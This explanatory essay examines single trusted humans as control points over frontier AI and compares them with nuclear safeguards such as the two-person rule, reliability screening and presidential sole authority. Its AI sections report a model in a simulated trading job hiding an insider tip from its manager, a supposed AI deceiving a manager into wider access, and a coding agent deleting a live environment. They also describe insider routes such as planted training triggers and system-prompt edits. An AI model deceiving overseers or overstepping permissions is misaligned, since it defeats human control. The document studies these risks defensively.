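# Avoiding single trusted humans as the control point for powerful AI

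## How one person can come to control a powerful AI

Access to a powerful AI system, or influence over how it behaves, sometimes depends on one person, such as an engineer with the right password, a manager who must approve a release, or the head of the company that built the system. A control point is a person, role or credential that an important action on an AI system must go through. Armed forces, banks, hospitals and airlines have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, usually by requiring a second person. How much that helps depends on what the first person can do alone and why they might do the wrong thing.

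The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build them. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does its tasks well. The weights make up the model, so anyone who copies them can run it without the developer's safeguards. The developer also places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, before every conversation. It can be changed with only a text editor, without the computing power and expertise needed to change the weights.

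People inside AI companies often have a stronger model than anyone outside. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some staff also work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters of the public product.

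### Five ways to hold control

A copy of the weights gives the most complete control, because the developer cannot take it back. Delaney and colleagues distinguish copying from sabotage and misuse because someone with a copy can train away the safety measures and run the model on any suitable hardware. Mistral, a French AI company, had a model leak in early 2024. VentureBeat reported that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", not a member of Mistral's own staff. The damage was probably modest, since the leaked file was a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. Someone who cannot copy the weights may still be able to run the model on the company's own machines for private purposes.

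Whoever controls a model's training determines its weights. An insider can slip bad examples into the training data, or plant a trigger, a pattern that later switches on hidden behaviour. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that people with legitimate access can do this without the elaborate break-in an outsider would need. In August 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sacked an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. ByteDance denied reports of more than $10 million in damage and said its commercial models were unaffected, but the intern came from the advertising technology team and had no experience in the company's AI lab.

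Editing the system prompt is quicker and needs far less skill. A few sentences can change the model's answers in every later conversation. This happened in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after one employee edited its prompt.

A person can also control a powerful AI by having the authority to approve its release or its actions. Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks on real computer systems, and somebody decides what they may do there. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that in December 2025 an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system without needing a second person's approval. It says Kiro's solution was to delete the environment and rebuild it, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon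 rejects this framing and blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It says any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and calls the disruption "extremely limited" because it affected only a cost-tracking service in one region. But Amazon also responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which strongly suggests that one person's permissions had been enough to let Kiro make the changes.

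An executive can control a powerful AI without having any passwords, by telling the people who have them to copy the weights, change the training or approve the release. Such an order can have a large effect even when its purpose is good. In August 2026, one senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to a source in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

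### Six ways a trusted person goes wrong

An insider is someone with authorised access who does harm with it, whether by intent, under coercion, by deception or by mistake. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses narrower wording, "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways", although its own classification has room for unwitting insiders. The wider definition is more useful here because an engineer who wipes a system does the same damage whether or not they meant harm.

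The familiar case is an insider who acts with malice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI trade secrets to help China. Martin and Mercer think the most dangerous insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state. AI tools can make such insiders more effective. US prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reports that a court filing also describes the engineer using an AI tool meant for employees to work out which OpenAI officials would probably meet Saudi ministers. These allegations have not been proven in court.

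A coerced person does harm unwillingly, because someone has threatened a relative or holds a damaging secret. Hiring checks may find nothing because the coercion can begin after the person is hired. A confidential channel for staff to report that someone is targeting them might help, and Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators whether their staff have one.

A person who is misled may willingly do the wrong thing. The false information can come from a con artist, and now also from the AI. Fortune (2026) reported that, after outages on Amazon's retail site, the company said only one incident involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". No one was trying to deceive the engineer. Martin and Mercer describe a more worrying experiment, in which a language model in a simulated trading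 job acted on an insider tip and then consistently hid the real reason from its manager. They also imagine an AI asking its manager for wider access on the pretext that it cannot do its work without it. If one manager alone grants such requests, the AI could gain that access by deceiving one person.

Impairment is anything that leaves a well-meaning person unfit to judge, such as exhaustion, drink, drugs or illness. People also make honest mistakes when they are not impaired, and sometimes the person whose judgement the system depends on is absent.

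*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early experiment in training language models from human ratings, in which a bug went uncorrected while the researchers slept. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the term that keeps the output close to natural language, so the model stayed fluent while it learned to do the opposite of what its raters wanted. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers discovered the problem when the training run had finished.

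No background check would have prevented that. Most safeguards likewise address only one or two of the six failures. Activity logs may deter a thief who fears prison, but they do little for someone whose family is under threat. A deputy can step in when the trusted person is absent, but is also one more person who might steal the weights. Amazon says its Kiro agent asks for authorisation by default before it acts, which is a sensible check on the agent but does not stop an engineer whom the agent has misled from approving the action.

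### What organisations do about it

Fields with long experience rely on a few basic arrangements. A personnel reliability program screens people and continues to observe them to decide who may hold a sensitive post and who must leave it. Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody can both carry it out and approve it. The two-person rule goes further and requires two authorised people for a sensitive act, each able to recognise and stop a wrong act by the other. That ability is the demanding part of the rule, and a colleague who signs without understanding does not meet it. In computing, the same idea is called two-party authorization, where the system refuses a request until a second person approves it.

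Martin and Mercer sort protective measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures come before an organisation grants access, and include checks on identity, criminal record, work history and possibly debts. In-trust measures are monitoring, aftercare, and channels for colleagues to raise concerns, and they last as long as the person has access. Foundations, such as governance and culture, support both. No group covers the end of trust, though Martin and Mercer do describe "privilege creep", in which people who change roles keep their old access rights because nobody cancels them.

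Screening people before trusting them cannot provide much of the protection needed against insiders. Most known insiders turned harmful after they joined, according to Martin and Mercer, and the personality traits that predict insider behaviour, such as narcissism, raise the risk only slightly. They acknowledge that many practices in the field rest on limited evidence. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says no single process or technology can ever be an adequate defence.

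### The arithmetic of a second person

Suppose that one trusted person goes wrong with probability p over some period. If a harmful act needs two people, both have to go wrong, and the probability of that is

p × q

where q is the chance that the second person fails given that the first has. With p at 1 percent, one person acting alone gives odds of 1 in 100. A pair gives the following:

| q | p × q | Odds | Improvement over one person |
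|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.01 percent | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 10 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |
| 50 percent | 0.5 percent | 1 in 200 | 2 times |

The top row assumes that the two people fail independently, meaning that one person's failure doesn't change the probability of the other's. The improvement is 1/q whatever p is. This is useful because nobody knows p very well. Capable insiders hide, and Martin and Mercer warn that organisations mistake a lack of evidence of insiders for evidence that there are none.

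Nuclear engineers have long refused to assume that human errors are independent. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) explains that THERP, a standard technique for estimating human error in nuclear plants, grades how much one action depends on an earlier one in five levels, from zero to complete dependence. For a person who would fail 1 percent of the time alone, THERP's equations put q at about 6 percent under low dependence, 15 percent under moderate and just over 50 percent under high. Under complete dependence, q is 100 percent and the second person adds no protection. These grades concern mistakes at work and offer little evidence about spies, but they do suggest that the bottom row of the table is not far-fetched.

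A common-cause failure is one event or pressure that defeats several safeguards at once. The term comes from engineering. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses it when two or more components fail within the same period through a shared cause, and the University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* warns that such failures can make a standard reliability model dangerously underestimate risk. Two people can also fail through a shared cause, since they may report to the same boss, work the same night shift, read the same outdated wiki or take advice from the same AI model.

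So q varies even for a fixed pair. A second reviewer may catch a typing error nearly every time but miss a forged document that has already fooled a colleague. A malicious person can also keep asking different approvers until one agrees. If there are ten possible approvers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of approving a bad request, someone free to ask all ten succeeds almost 10 percent of the time.

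Adding people who can each act alone doesn't help either. If ten such people each have a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is again nearly 10 percent, and with a hundred people it is 63 percent. *AI Security Priorities* passes on advice from the research organisation RAND to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems, and these figures are a good reason to do so. Spreading trust among more people makes a harmful act harder only when the act requires several of them together.

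### What each approver costs

Every required approver adds delay. AsiaOne notes that security layers can slow AI development, and the companies are racing each other. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by AsiaOne, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". An hour's wait for a signature is a nuisance in ordinary work, but if the signature is needed to cut off a connection while someone is copying the weights, the wait gives them another hour to copy.

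Requiring more than one approver can also leave nobody able to act. If each approver is unavailable 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, requiring two particular people blocks action 9.75 percent of the time, and requiring three blocks it 14.3 percent of the time. Organisations can avoid much of this with k-of-n control, which requires at least k of n designated people to act together.

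The opposite rule works better for stopping something. If any one of several people can halt a training run, a bad run continues only when all of them fail to stop it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* draws this lesson from the night when the reward was reversed, and suggests a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any rater stop the run while the researchers slept. One mistaken or malicious rater could also stop a good training run, but this usually does little harm because the researchers can restart it in the morning.

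## Nuclear weapons crews: reliability screening and the two-person rule

The US armed forces use both screening and the two-person rule to keep any one person from misusing a nuclear weapon. They use a screening scheme called the Personnel Reliability Program to decide who may work with the weapons, their launch codes and the nuclear material inside them. The two-person rule applies to those people while they work, because someone who passed every check last year may be unfit to be alone with a warhead today. The Department of Energy, which builds the warheads, runs a closely related scheme, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

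### Which jobs need screening

*Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a Department of Defense manual last amended in 2022, bases screening on the job and classifies every nuclear post as either critical or controlled. A post is critical if its holder has both access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to misuse it, can directly or indirectly cause a launch, or controls launch codes and similar material. Missile crews and bomber pilots hold critical posts. A post is controlled if its holder has access but not the technical knowledge (a crane operator, for example), guards the weapons, or controls who comes near them. Cooks and clerks without access need no certification.

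The definitions depend on what someone could do unnoticed. Access means the opportunity to tamper. Visitors do not have access while a certified person who could spot a wrong act is watching them. Technical knowledge means knowing enough to arm, release, disable or detonate a weapon in a way that normal monitoring could miss. The critical list also includes people who could impair "near-single-point-failure elements" of the nuclear command system, which are parts whose loss would nearly disable the whole system.

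Commanders must keep these posts to the minimum the mission needs, and certifying officials review the list every year.

### How a person gets in

The certifying official, usually the unit's commander, decides whether a candidate is reliable. This official must have enough personal contact with subordinates to keep judging them after they start work.

The first check is a background investigation. A critical post requires eligibility for a Top Secret clearance and a controlled post requires eligibility for Secret, normally with an investigation completed in the past five years. Investigators repeat the investigation every five years. People in certain command and control posts also face random polygraph tests.

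Medical staff then review the candidate's health records. A designated clinician, the "competent medical authority", decides which facts could affect reliability and passes them to the certifying official, who makes the final judgement. The certifying official also reads the personnel file in detail and interviews the candidate in person about the standards, the candidate's importance to national security, and the duty to report problems. Drug testing is mandatory, and the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) requires a test every calendar year for that service's certified military members.

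The Department of Defense asks for an "overall common sense judgment" of the whole person, with guidance on what should count but no scoring formula. Large debts and unexplained wealth count against a candidate because they may point to theft or bribery. An embarrassing secret matters because someone could use it for blackmail. Counselling, repayment of debts or a long period without further trouble can count in the candidate's favour. A few things rule a person out altogether, including drug trafficking, a severe substance use disorder and any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. The certifying official's loss of confidence in a person also rules them out, even without any other finding.

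People remain under observation after certification, on and off duty. They agree to let officials review their medical, police, employment and credit records. They must also report anything about themselves or their certified colleagues that might affect reliability. Continuing observation matters a great deal if, as Martin and Mercer say, most known insiders turned harmful only after they joined.

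### How a person loses the post

A second official, the reviewing official, sits above the certifying official and manages the program. Authority over the main decisions looks like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Further approval |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a candidate | Certifying official, after the clearance and medical checks | None routinely |
| Suspend | Certifying official | None |
| Decertify (remove) | Certifying official | Reviewing official |
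| Reinstate | Certifying or reviewing official makes the request | Head of the military department or agency |

A suspension takes someone off nuclear duties without starting decertification. It lasts up to three months at first, and the certifying official can extend it in three-month steps to a total of one year. To decertify someone, the certifying official must give written reasons within 15 working days of the decision. The reviewing official then examines the case and may hear from the person. If the decertification stands, it goes on their permanent record.

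A person who has been removed can be reinstated once the reason for removal no longer exists, but must repeat the initial screening. Someone removed for alcohol use disorder must first complete intensive treatment and a year of aftercare, and then get a favourable psychological evaluation.

One official can therefore take a person off duty at once, but a decertified person can return only with approval from the top of the organisation. This makes sense when a wrongful suspension loses a few months of someone's work and a wrongful admission could do far more harm. Admission is less well protected, because the reviewing official must examine every decertification but reviews other people's records only "as necessary". A careless or overly friendly certifying official could let the wrong person in, though there is partial protection because someone higher up must screen and certify that official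 too.

### What the second person must be able to do

The U.S. Air Force calls its version of the two-person rule the two-person concept. Its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires both members of a team to be able to detect and stop a wrong act promptly, have certification and safety training, know the safety requirements of the task, and have their commander's authorisation to do it.

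The Air Force marks the areas around weapons and critical components as no-lone zones, where nobody may be alone. A violation occurs when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, even if they touched nothing, and everyone has a duty to report it. If three people are working together, one may go unescorted to a lavatory inside the zone, provided that nothing in the lavatory gives access to the weapon. The guard at the entrance cannot count as the second member of a team inside, presumably because someone watching the door cannot also watch what the other person is doing.

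Locks can enforce the same principle when no team is present. One approved way to store critical components is behind two padlocks, with no one person able to open both. The Air Force also keeps launch codes apart, so that no person or courier team ever handles a set of codes that reveals what is needed to enable or launch a weapon.

Some rules try to make the second check independent of the first. Before a simulated launch test, a two-person team must confirm that the maintenance crew has disconnected the missile's first-stage ignition cable and pinned its safety devices. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) does not allow anyone who helped prepare the site to do this "last-look" inspection.

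Similarly, two people with interim certification may not form a team. The certifying official can grant this status when a unit needs someone before the background investigation is finished, if the person holds a suitable older or lower clearance and has passed every other check. Supervisors and entry controllers must know who has interim certification, and entry lists and badges must show it.

The Department of Defense manual gives no reason for this rule, but a possible reason is that two people with unfinished investigations might both have something in their past that a finished one would uncover. A single gap in the screening could then let two unreliable people onto the same team. The pairing rule guarantees that every team has at least one fully investigated member, so a foreign intelligence service trying to pair two recruits would have to get one of them through the whole process.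 Similarly, the Air Force bars pilots with interim certification from flying single-seat aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, because there is no second crew member.

### A launch order reaches a missile crew

Two officers control a group of Minuteman III missiles, the US land-based nuclear missile, from an underground launch control centre some distance away. They lock themselves in behind a blast door, and on a quiet shift one of them may sleep. The Air Force requires both to stay awake whenever the risk rises, for example when the container of authentication codes is unlocked, when a tamper seal is in doubt or when most kinds of visitor are present. Certain senior commanders may visit while one officer sleeps, unless they have had access to studies of how someone might carry out an unauthorised launch.

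When a launch order arrives, both officers must authenticate it (check that it is genuine). It is not their role to judge whether the order is wise, and the president can give it without anyone else's consent. Until they have authenticated it, the switches for enabling and launching the missiles must stay in their set positions. The crew then sends an enable command, which readies the missiles, and a launch command. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed.

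Two officers in one capsule cannot launch missiles immediately on their own authority. Their launch command counts as one vote and starts a timer of at least 30 minutes. During that time, crews in other capsules can see the command, and any one of them can cancel it. They must start cancelling it immediately if they see signs of an unauthorised launch. A launch command from a second capsule supplies a second vote, which removes the need to wait for the timer. An immediate launch therefore requires four officers in two places.

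If the timer runs out and nobody has cancelled the command, one vote is enough to launch. This rule presumably exists so that a single capsule can still launch after an attack has destroyed the others. It also means that a rogue crew can be stopped only if another crew is watching and able to cancel the command.

The Air Force has rules for when that second crew is missing. Normally at least two capsules must be able to monitor and inhibit each missile. If only one can, technicians may make the affected missiles safe by hand. Otherwise the remaining capsule generally loses its launch codes and keeps only the ability to inhibit, and both officers must stay awake. At high states of alert, commanders may need a lone capsule to be able to launch. Two full crews then serve inside it, and both must authenticate the order. This keeps the second crew's check, but the four officers share a room and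 may be influenced by the same rumours and fears.

### How many people the program removes

At the end of 2016 the program covered 10,603 people, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Of these, 5,919 were in the Air Force, 3,880 in the Navy, 693 in the Marine Corps and 111 in the Army. Another 36,464 members of the Air Force's security forces came under a parallel scheme, Arming and Use of Force, which applies the same essential standards to guards at nuclear and non-nuclear bases.

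GAO also reports that in early 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 security staff whom it had previously decertified or refused. It found 2,628 of them, or 83 percent, eligible. The other 539 had to retrain for a different job or leave the service. The original grounds for exclusion could include injuries that had since healed or conditions that no longer disqualified people, such as poor job performance after undergoing hypnosis.

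Many of the people in the 83 percent may have been rightly off duty at the time, and the Air Force had a reason to judge them generously because it was short of qualified guards. The figure therefore can't be read as the share of removals that were wrong. The 3,167 covers an unstated number of years and mixes people who lost their certification with others who never had it, so it can't be converted into an annual removal rate.

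Annual figures do exist inside the government. By 15 February each year, the services must tell the Department of Defense how many people they decertified in the previous calendar year. They sort the cases under nine headings:

- personal conduct
- emotional, mental and personality disorders
- finances
- criminal conduct
- drug misuse
- alcohol
- sexual harassment
- security violations
- other medical conditions

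GAO's report gives neither the yearly rates nor this breakdown. Both would be useful, because a program that mostly removes heavy drinkers protects against different dangers than one that mostly catches spies.

### The exam cheating at Malmstrom

The program's best-documented failure, at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, came to light in January 2014. The main account is the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), given by Secretary Deborah Lee James, the service's civilian head, and Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led its nuclear command.

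Criminal investigators looking into alleged drug activity by several Air Force officers, including three missile officers at Malmstrom, found answers to missile crews' monthly proficiency tests on the officers' phones. Four officers were at the centre of a ring that shared answers by text message and photographs, one of which showed a classified answer. Based on evidence from the phones, the cheating may have started as early as November 2011 and continued as late as November 2013.

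Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* gives an initial count of 34 officers who had cheated or known about the cheating. By March, investigators had looked at 100 officers. An Air Force inquiry reviewed 88 of the cases, found evidence of misconduct by 79 officers and cleared nine. The magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014) puts the number of launch officers at the base at roughly 190, so about four in ten had cheated or kept quiet about it.

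Wilson said none of them needed the answers to pass. The pass mark was 90 percent, but officers felt they had to score 100 because some commanders used the scores alone to decide promotions. James said the need for perfection had created "a climate of undue stress" (Garamone, 2014, *Air Force officials address systemic problems in ICBM force*). The retest results support the claim that most crews knew the material. Of 472 officers across the missile force who retook the exam, 95.6 percent passed, which Air & Space Forces Magazine says was in line with past averages.

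The failure to report the cheating was worse for the reliability program than the cheating itself. Every certified officer had a duty to report anything that cast doubt on a colleague's reliability. Dozens knew about the cheating over two years, but it took an unrelated drug investigation to expose it. James said, in effect, that things could have been very different if one person had spoken up. The commanders had not noticed the cheating either. Nine leaders, including four squadron commanders, lost their posts and the wing commander resigned, although none of them had taken part. Unit commanders generally serve as certifying officials, so some of the people responsible for judging the crews' reliability had missed misconduct by a large share of those crews.

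Peer reporting probably suffered a common-cause failure, because the peers were under the same pressure. They took the same tests and competed for the same promotions, and anyone who reported a friend might have revealed their own part in the cheating. If the Air Force had paired its 190 officers at random, about one crew in six would have consisted of two officers implicated in the cheating, and about two in three would have included at least one. Sharing test answers is very far from launching a missile, and nothing in the briefing suggests that anyone broke the two-person rule on duty. But these figures show how much a shared culture can weaken a safeguard that relies on officers to report each other.

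It is unclear how far the problem spread. Wilson said that the evidence did not point to any other base, and that the incident would probably never have happened without the ringleaders. But investigators quoted by the Observer-Reporter said that the young officers had probably adopted standards that "almost certainly pre-dated the current crop of commanders". Wilson's evidence about other bases is weak. Investigators held focus groups there, and Wilson asked every crew member to declare any disqualifying information. Nobody at the other bases did, but Malmstrom's officers had also kept quiet for two years under a similar duty.

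### Fear of removal, and the reforms

Taking people off duty for medical reasons also gives them a reason to avoid doctors. Certified people may fear losing the job if they ask for help with depression, drinking or debt, and those who stay silent remain on duty without help. The Department of Defense has tried to limit this problem. When someone seeks care after a personal trauma, the clinician must report a diagnosis that could affect reliability but must not disclose the event behind it. Someone who reports a sexual assault in confidence can come off nuclear duty without the commander learning why. However, suspected suicidal behaviour brings an automatic suspension until a mental health assessment is complete. This may well be necessary, but it could discourage someone from confiding in a colleague.

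Before the reforms, some units made the incentive much worse. GAO reports that inspectors went through hundreds of personnel and medical files to check whether commanders had been right to trust each person. Inspectors cited units for filling in forms with the wrong colour of ink, and they could mark a commander down over something like a routine eye test, even if the certified person had done the job without any trouble. Some commanders protected themselves by suspending people for every medical appointment off the base, whether or not it could affect their reliability. This shows that seeing a doctor could carry a penalty, but not how many people skipped appointments.

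Two wider reviews followed Malmstrom. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel asked a retired general and a retired admiral to lead the external review, which spent 90 days examining Air Force and Navy operations (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015). The reviews found that the reliability programs had become too complex, and that units were preparing for inspections instead of making sure their people were reliable.

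The armed forces changed several things in response:

- Inspections now come every 24 months instead of every 18. Inspectors rely mainly on interviews and discussions of hypothetical cases, and the Air Force checks records only if the answers reveal a lack of knowledge.
- The Pentagon reduced the standards to nine essential elements and dropped an older procedure that temporarily decertified people as soon as damaging information appeared.
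- A central Air Force office now does the initial paperwork for many people moving into nuclear jobs. Commanders outside the nuclear force used to do it, and applied the standards too strictly or too loosely.
- Air Force guards no longer have to qualify under two reliability schemes at once.

At Malmstrom and the other missile bases, the U.S. Air Force made the monthly tests pass or fail and stopped recording scores. It planned to judge crews more by watching them at work. Wilson also wanted to give decisions back to the crews. Junior officers had been phoning their squadron commanders for permission on matters a lieutenant should be able to decide. These extra approvals had slowed the work and taught young officers to wait for orders, and they had not exposed the cheating.

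The early evidence was encouraging, but it came from managers at a single nuclear wing that had recently been inspected. They told GAO that people felt more comfortable disclosing their own problems and mistakes after the inspections changed, which is the right outcome to look for. By April 2017 the Pentagon had closed 77 of the 247 tasks that came out of the reviews. Officials expected to need 15 years to carry out most of the recommendations and find out whether they had worked. The Air Force was still simplifying the program in 2024, when it revised its manual to help certifying officials reach decisions more efficiently.

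### What the absence of an unauthorised launch can prove

The United States has never had an unauthorised nuclear launch, but this is weak evidence that the program prevented one. Missile crews first stood alert in 1959, according to Wilson, so the record covers 67 years by 2026. If the risk were the same every year and the years were independent, a yearly chance of up to about 4 percent would still be compatible with that record at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The true chance may be thousands of times lower, but 67 years without a launch is too short a record to show that.

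There is also no comparison group, because no one has tested a similar missile force without screening. Screening is also used alongside other protections. U.S. Air Force doctrine lists it with the two-person concept and permissive action links, which are coded locks that prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon without an authorised code. A clean record could be mostly due to the locks, or it could be because very few officers would ever want to start a nuclear war.

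Lesser failures are a better guide because they happen often enough to study. On that evidence, screening deserves less confidence than the two-person rule. Screening depends on people admitting their own problems, reporting their friends and being honest with a commander who can remove them. At Malmstrom, dozens of certified officers failed to do so for two years. The launch procedure depends less on honesty, because a lone officer cannot reach both keys and another crew has half an hour to cancel a launch ordered by a single capsule. But it still needs someone in that other capsule who is willing to cancel the launch, and it relies on screening to select that person.

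## The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike

Missile crews are subject to checks, but the president can order a nuclear strike, including a first strike, without anyone else's consent. This power, known as sole authority, covers a stockpile of nearly four thousand weapons. Advisers may object, but neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service.

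Sole authority began as a safeguard against the armed forces using nuclear weapons on their own initiative. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces it to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wrote on a memo about a third bomb that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Harry Truman had played little part in the orders for the first two. The weapons had no locks, so anyone who held one could detonate it. Truman later said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use one. The National Security Council made the rule formal policy in 1948.

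From 1956, President Dwight Eisenhower allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him, at first against bombers attacking the United States and later in reply to any major attack if they could not reach him in time. This increased the number of people who could act alone. McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that a subordinate commander could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Later presidents withdrew the permissions, apparently ending the last one in 1992.

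### From the president to the crews

A military aide carrying a 40-pound briefcase, the "football", follows the president everywhere. The briefcase holds communications equipment and a book of strike options that planners have prepared and lawyers have reviewed. The president can choose one of these options, ask for a new plan if there is time, or do nothing.

To give the order, the president contacts a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, and proves their identity with a code from a card called the "biscuit". Officers there turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which they could send within a minute. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. Land-based missiles can leave their silos about two minutes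 after the order arrives and submarine missiles can launch after about 15, and nobody can recall them once they are launched.

This code-checking is authentication, which only confirms who gave the order. The president alone makes the decision to allow the strike, which is called authorisation. A crew with matching codes knows the order is genuine, but not why the president gave it or even whether the country is under attack.

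Nearly every step below the president needs more than one person (a submarine launch reportedly takes four), but this requirement is meant to prevent a launch without an order. Each squadron has five missile capsules and needs votes from only two to launch, so its missiles would still go even if all six officers in the other three capsules refused. In the earlier formula, p × q, the crews' q is close to 100 percent when the mistake is the president's.

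### Who could refuse

The best chance of stopping a bad order comes before it reaches the crews. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who testified to the Senate in 2017, distinguishes the military waking up the president from the president waking up the military. When the president calls unprompted, no missiles are on their way, so the officers who take the call have time to ask questions. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would have wanted to know why the president was asking about nuclear weapons. He found it implausible that senior officers would simply carry out an illegal order, but he could not rule it out.

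Military law requires officers to refuse illegal orders and obey legal ones. Disobeying a legal order in wartime can carry the death penalty, and officers presume that their orders are legal. A nuclear strike must comply with the law of armed conflict, which requires military necessity, a distinction between military targets and civilians, and harm in proportion to the objective. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

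Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, published in March 2026, is more pessimistic. It points out that government lawyers upheld strikes on boats after accepting, apparently without question, President Trump's claim that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. They might uphold a nuclear strike in the same way.

An order can also be legal and still be a terrible idea. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff, is not very worried about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day. He sees much less protection against one who is erratic during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful. In his example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if someone could show that it would save 170 million Americans.

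### Hering, Schlesinger and Milley

In 1973, during President Richard Nixon's Watergate scandal, Major Harold Hering, who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training as a missile officer. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* describes him asking his instructor after class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". Hering later said he had assumed there were checks and balances to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim. The Air Force took him off the course and eventually discharged him.

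Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) calls this a question with no good answer, and that seems right for officers at Hering's level. An officer in a bunker cannot examine the president, and if every crew judged the president's sanity for itself, the force would not deter anyone. Any check has to come from people who know more than the crew does.

In 1974, as Nixon's presidency was collapsing, his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly tried to add a check on the president's orders. Executive Functions notes that the historical record remains contested. In one account, Schlesinger told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer, to check with him before carrying out the president's military orders. In another, he told commanders to check any nuclear launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. According to History News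 Network, the only evidence that Nixon or his staff considered using the military to save his presidency is Schlesinger's own remarks.

General Mark Milley's actions are better documented because he testified about them. Milley was chairman of the Joint Chiefs in January 2021, when a crowd of Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol. Knight-Boyle reports that, around the end of Trump's first term, Milley assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning a nuclear attack. He also advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. In September 2021, he defended the calls to China and his review of launch procedures before a House committee. He also wrote in a memo to Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command, and that his role was to join the conference that authenticates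 the order and make sure the president was "fully informed".

Milley said he was reminding officers of an existing step and was not claiming a veto. It is harder to establish whether the officers understood him that way or thought they should wait for his approval.

Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the legal power to block an order. Their instructions could have worked only if a duty officer had followed them instead of the president's, which would let a general block a good order as well as a bad one. Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, call reliance on disobedience without clear legal backing "unreliable" and warn that it would damage civilian control.

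### The argument from speed

Defenders of sole authority usually point first to the short time available. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Detecting the attack and sending the order take up part of this time, which leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide. A second official whose agreement was required might be dead, out of reach, or still arguing when the warheads landed. An enemy who expected such a delay might fear retaliation less.

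Another argument for sole authority is democratic, since voters choose the president but not the defense secretary or the generals. Duke University's *The Danger of Tampering with America’s Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017) adds that the system has helped deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. This is weak evidence for sole authority in particular, because nobody knows whether requiring a second signature would have weakened deterrence.

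The need for speed is a strong argument for letting the president alone order retaliation. Ronald Reagan wrote of having six minutes to decide "how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". But a president may also "ride out" an attack and retaliate later with the surviving forces, as Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* The ten-minute limit matters mainly for land-based missiles, which an attack could destroy in their silos.

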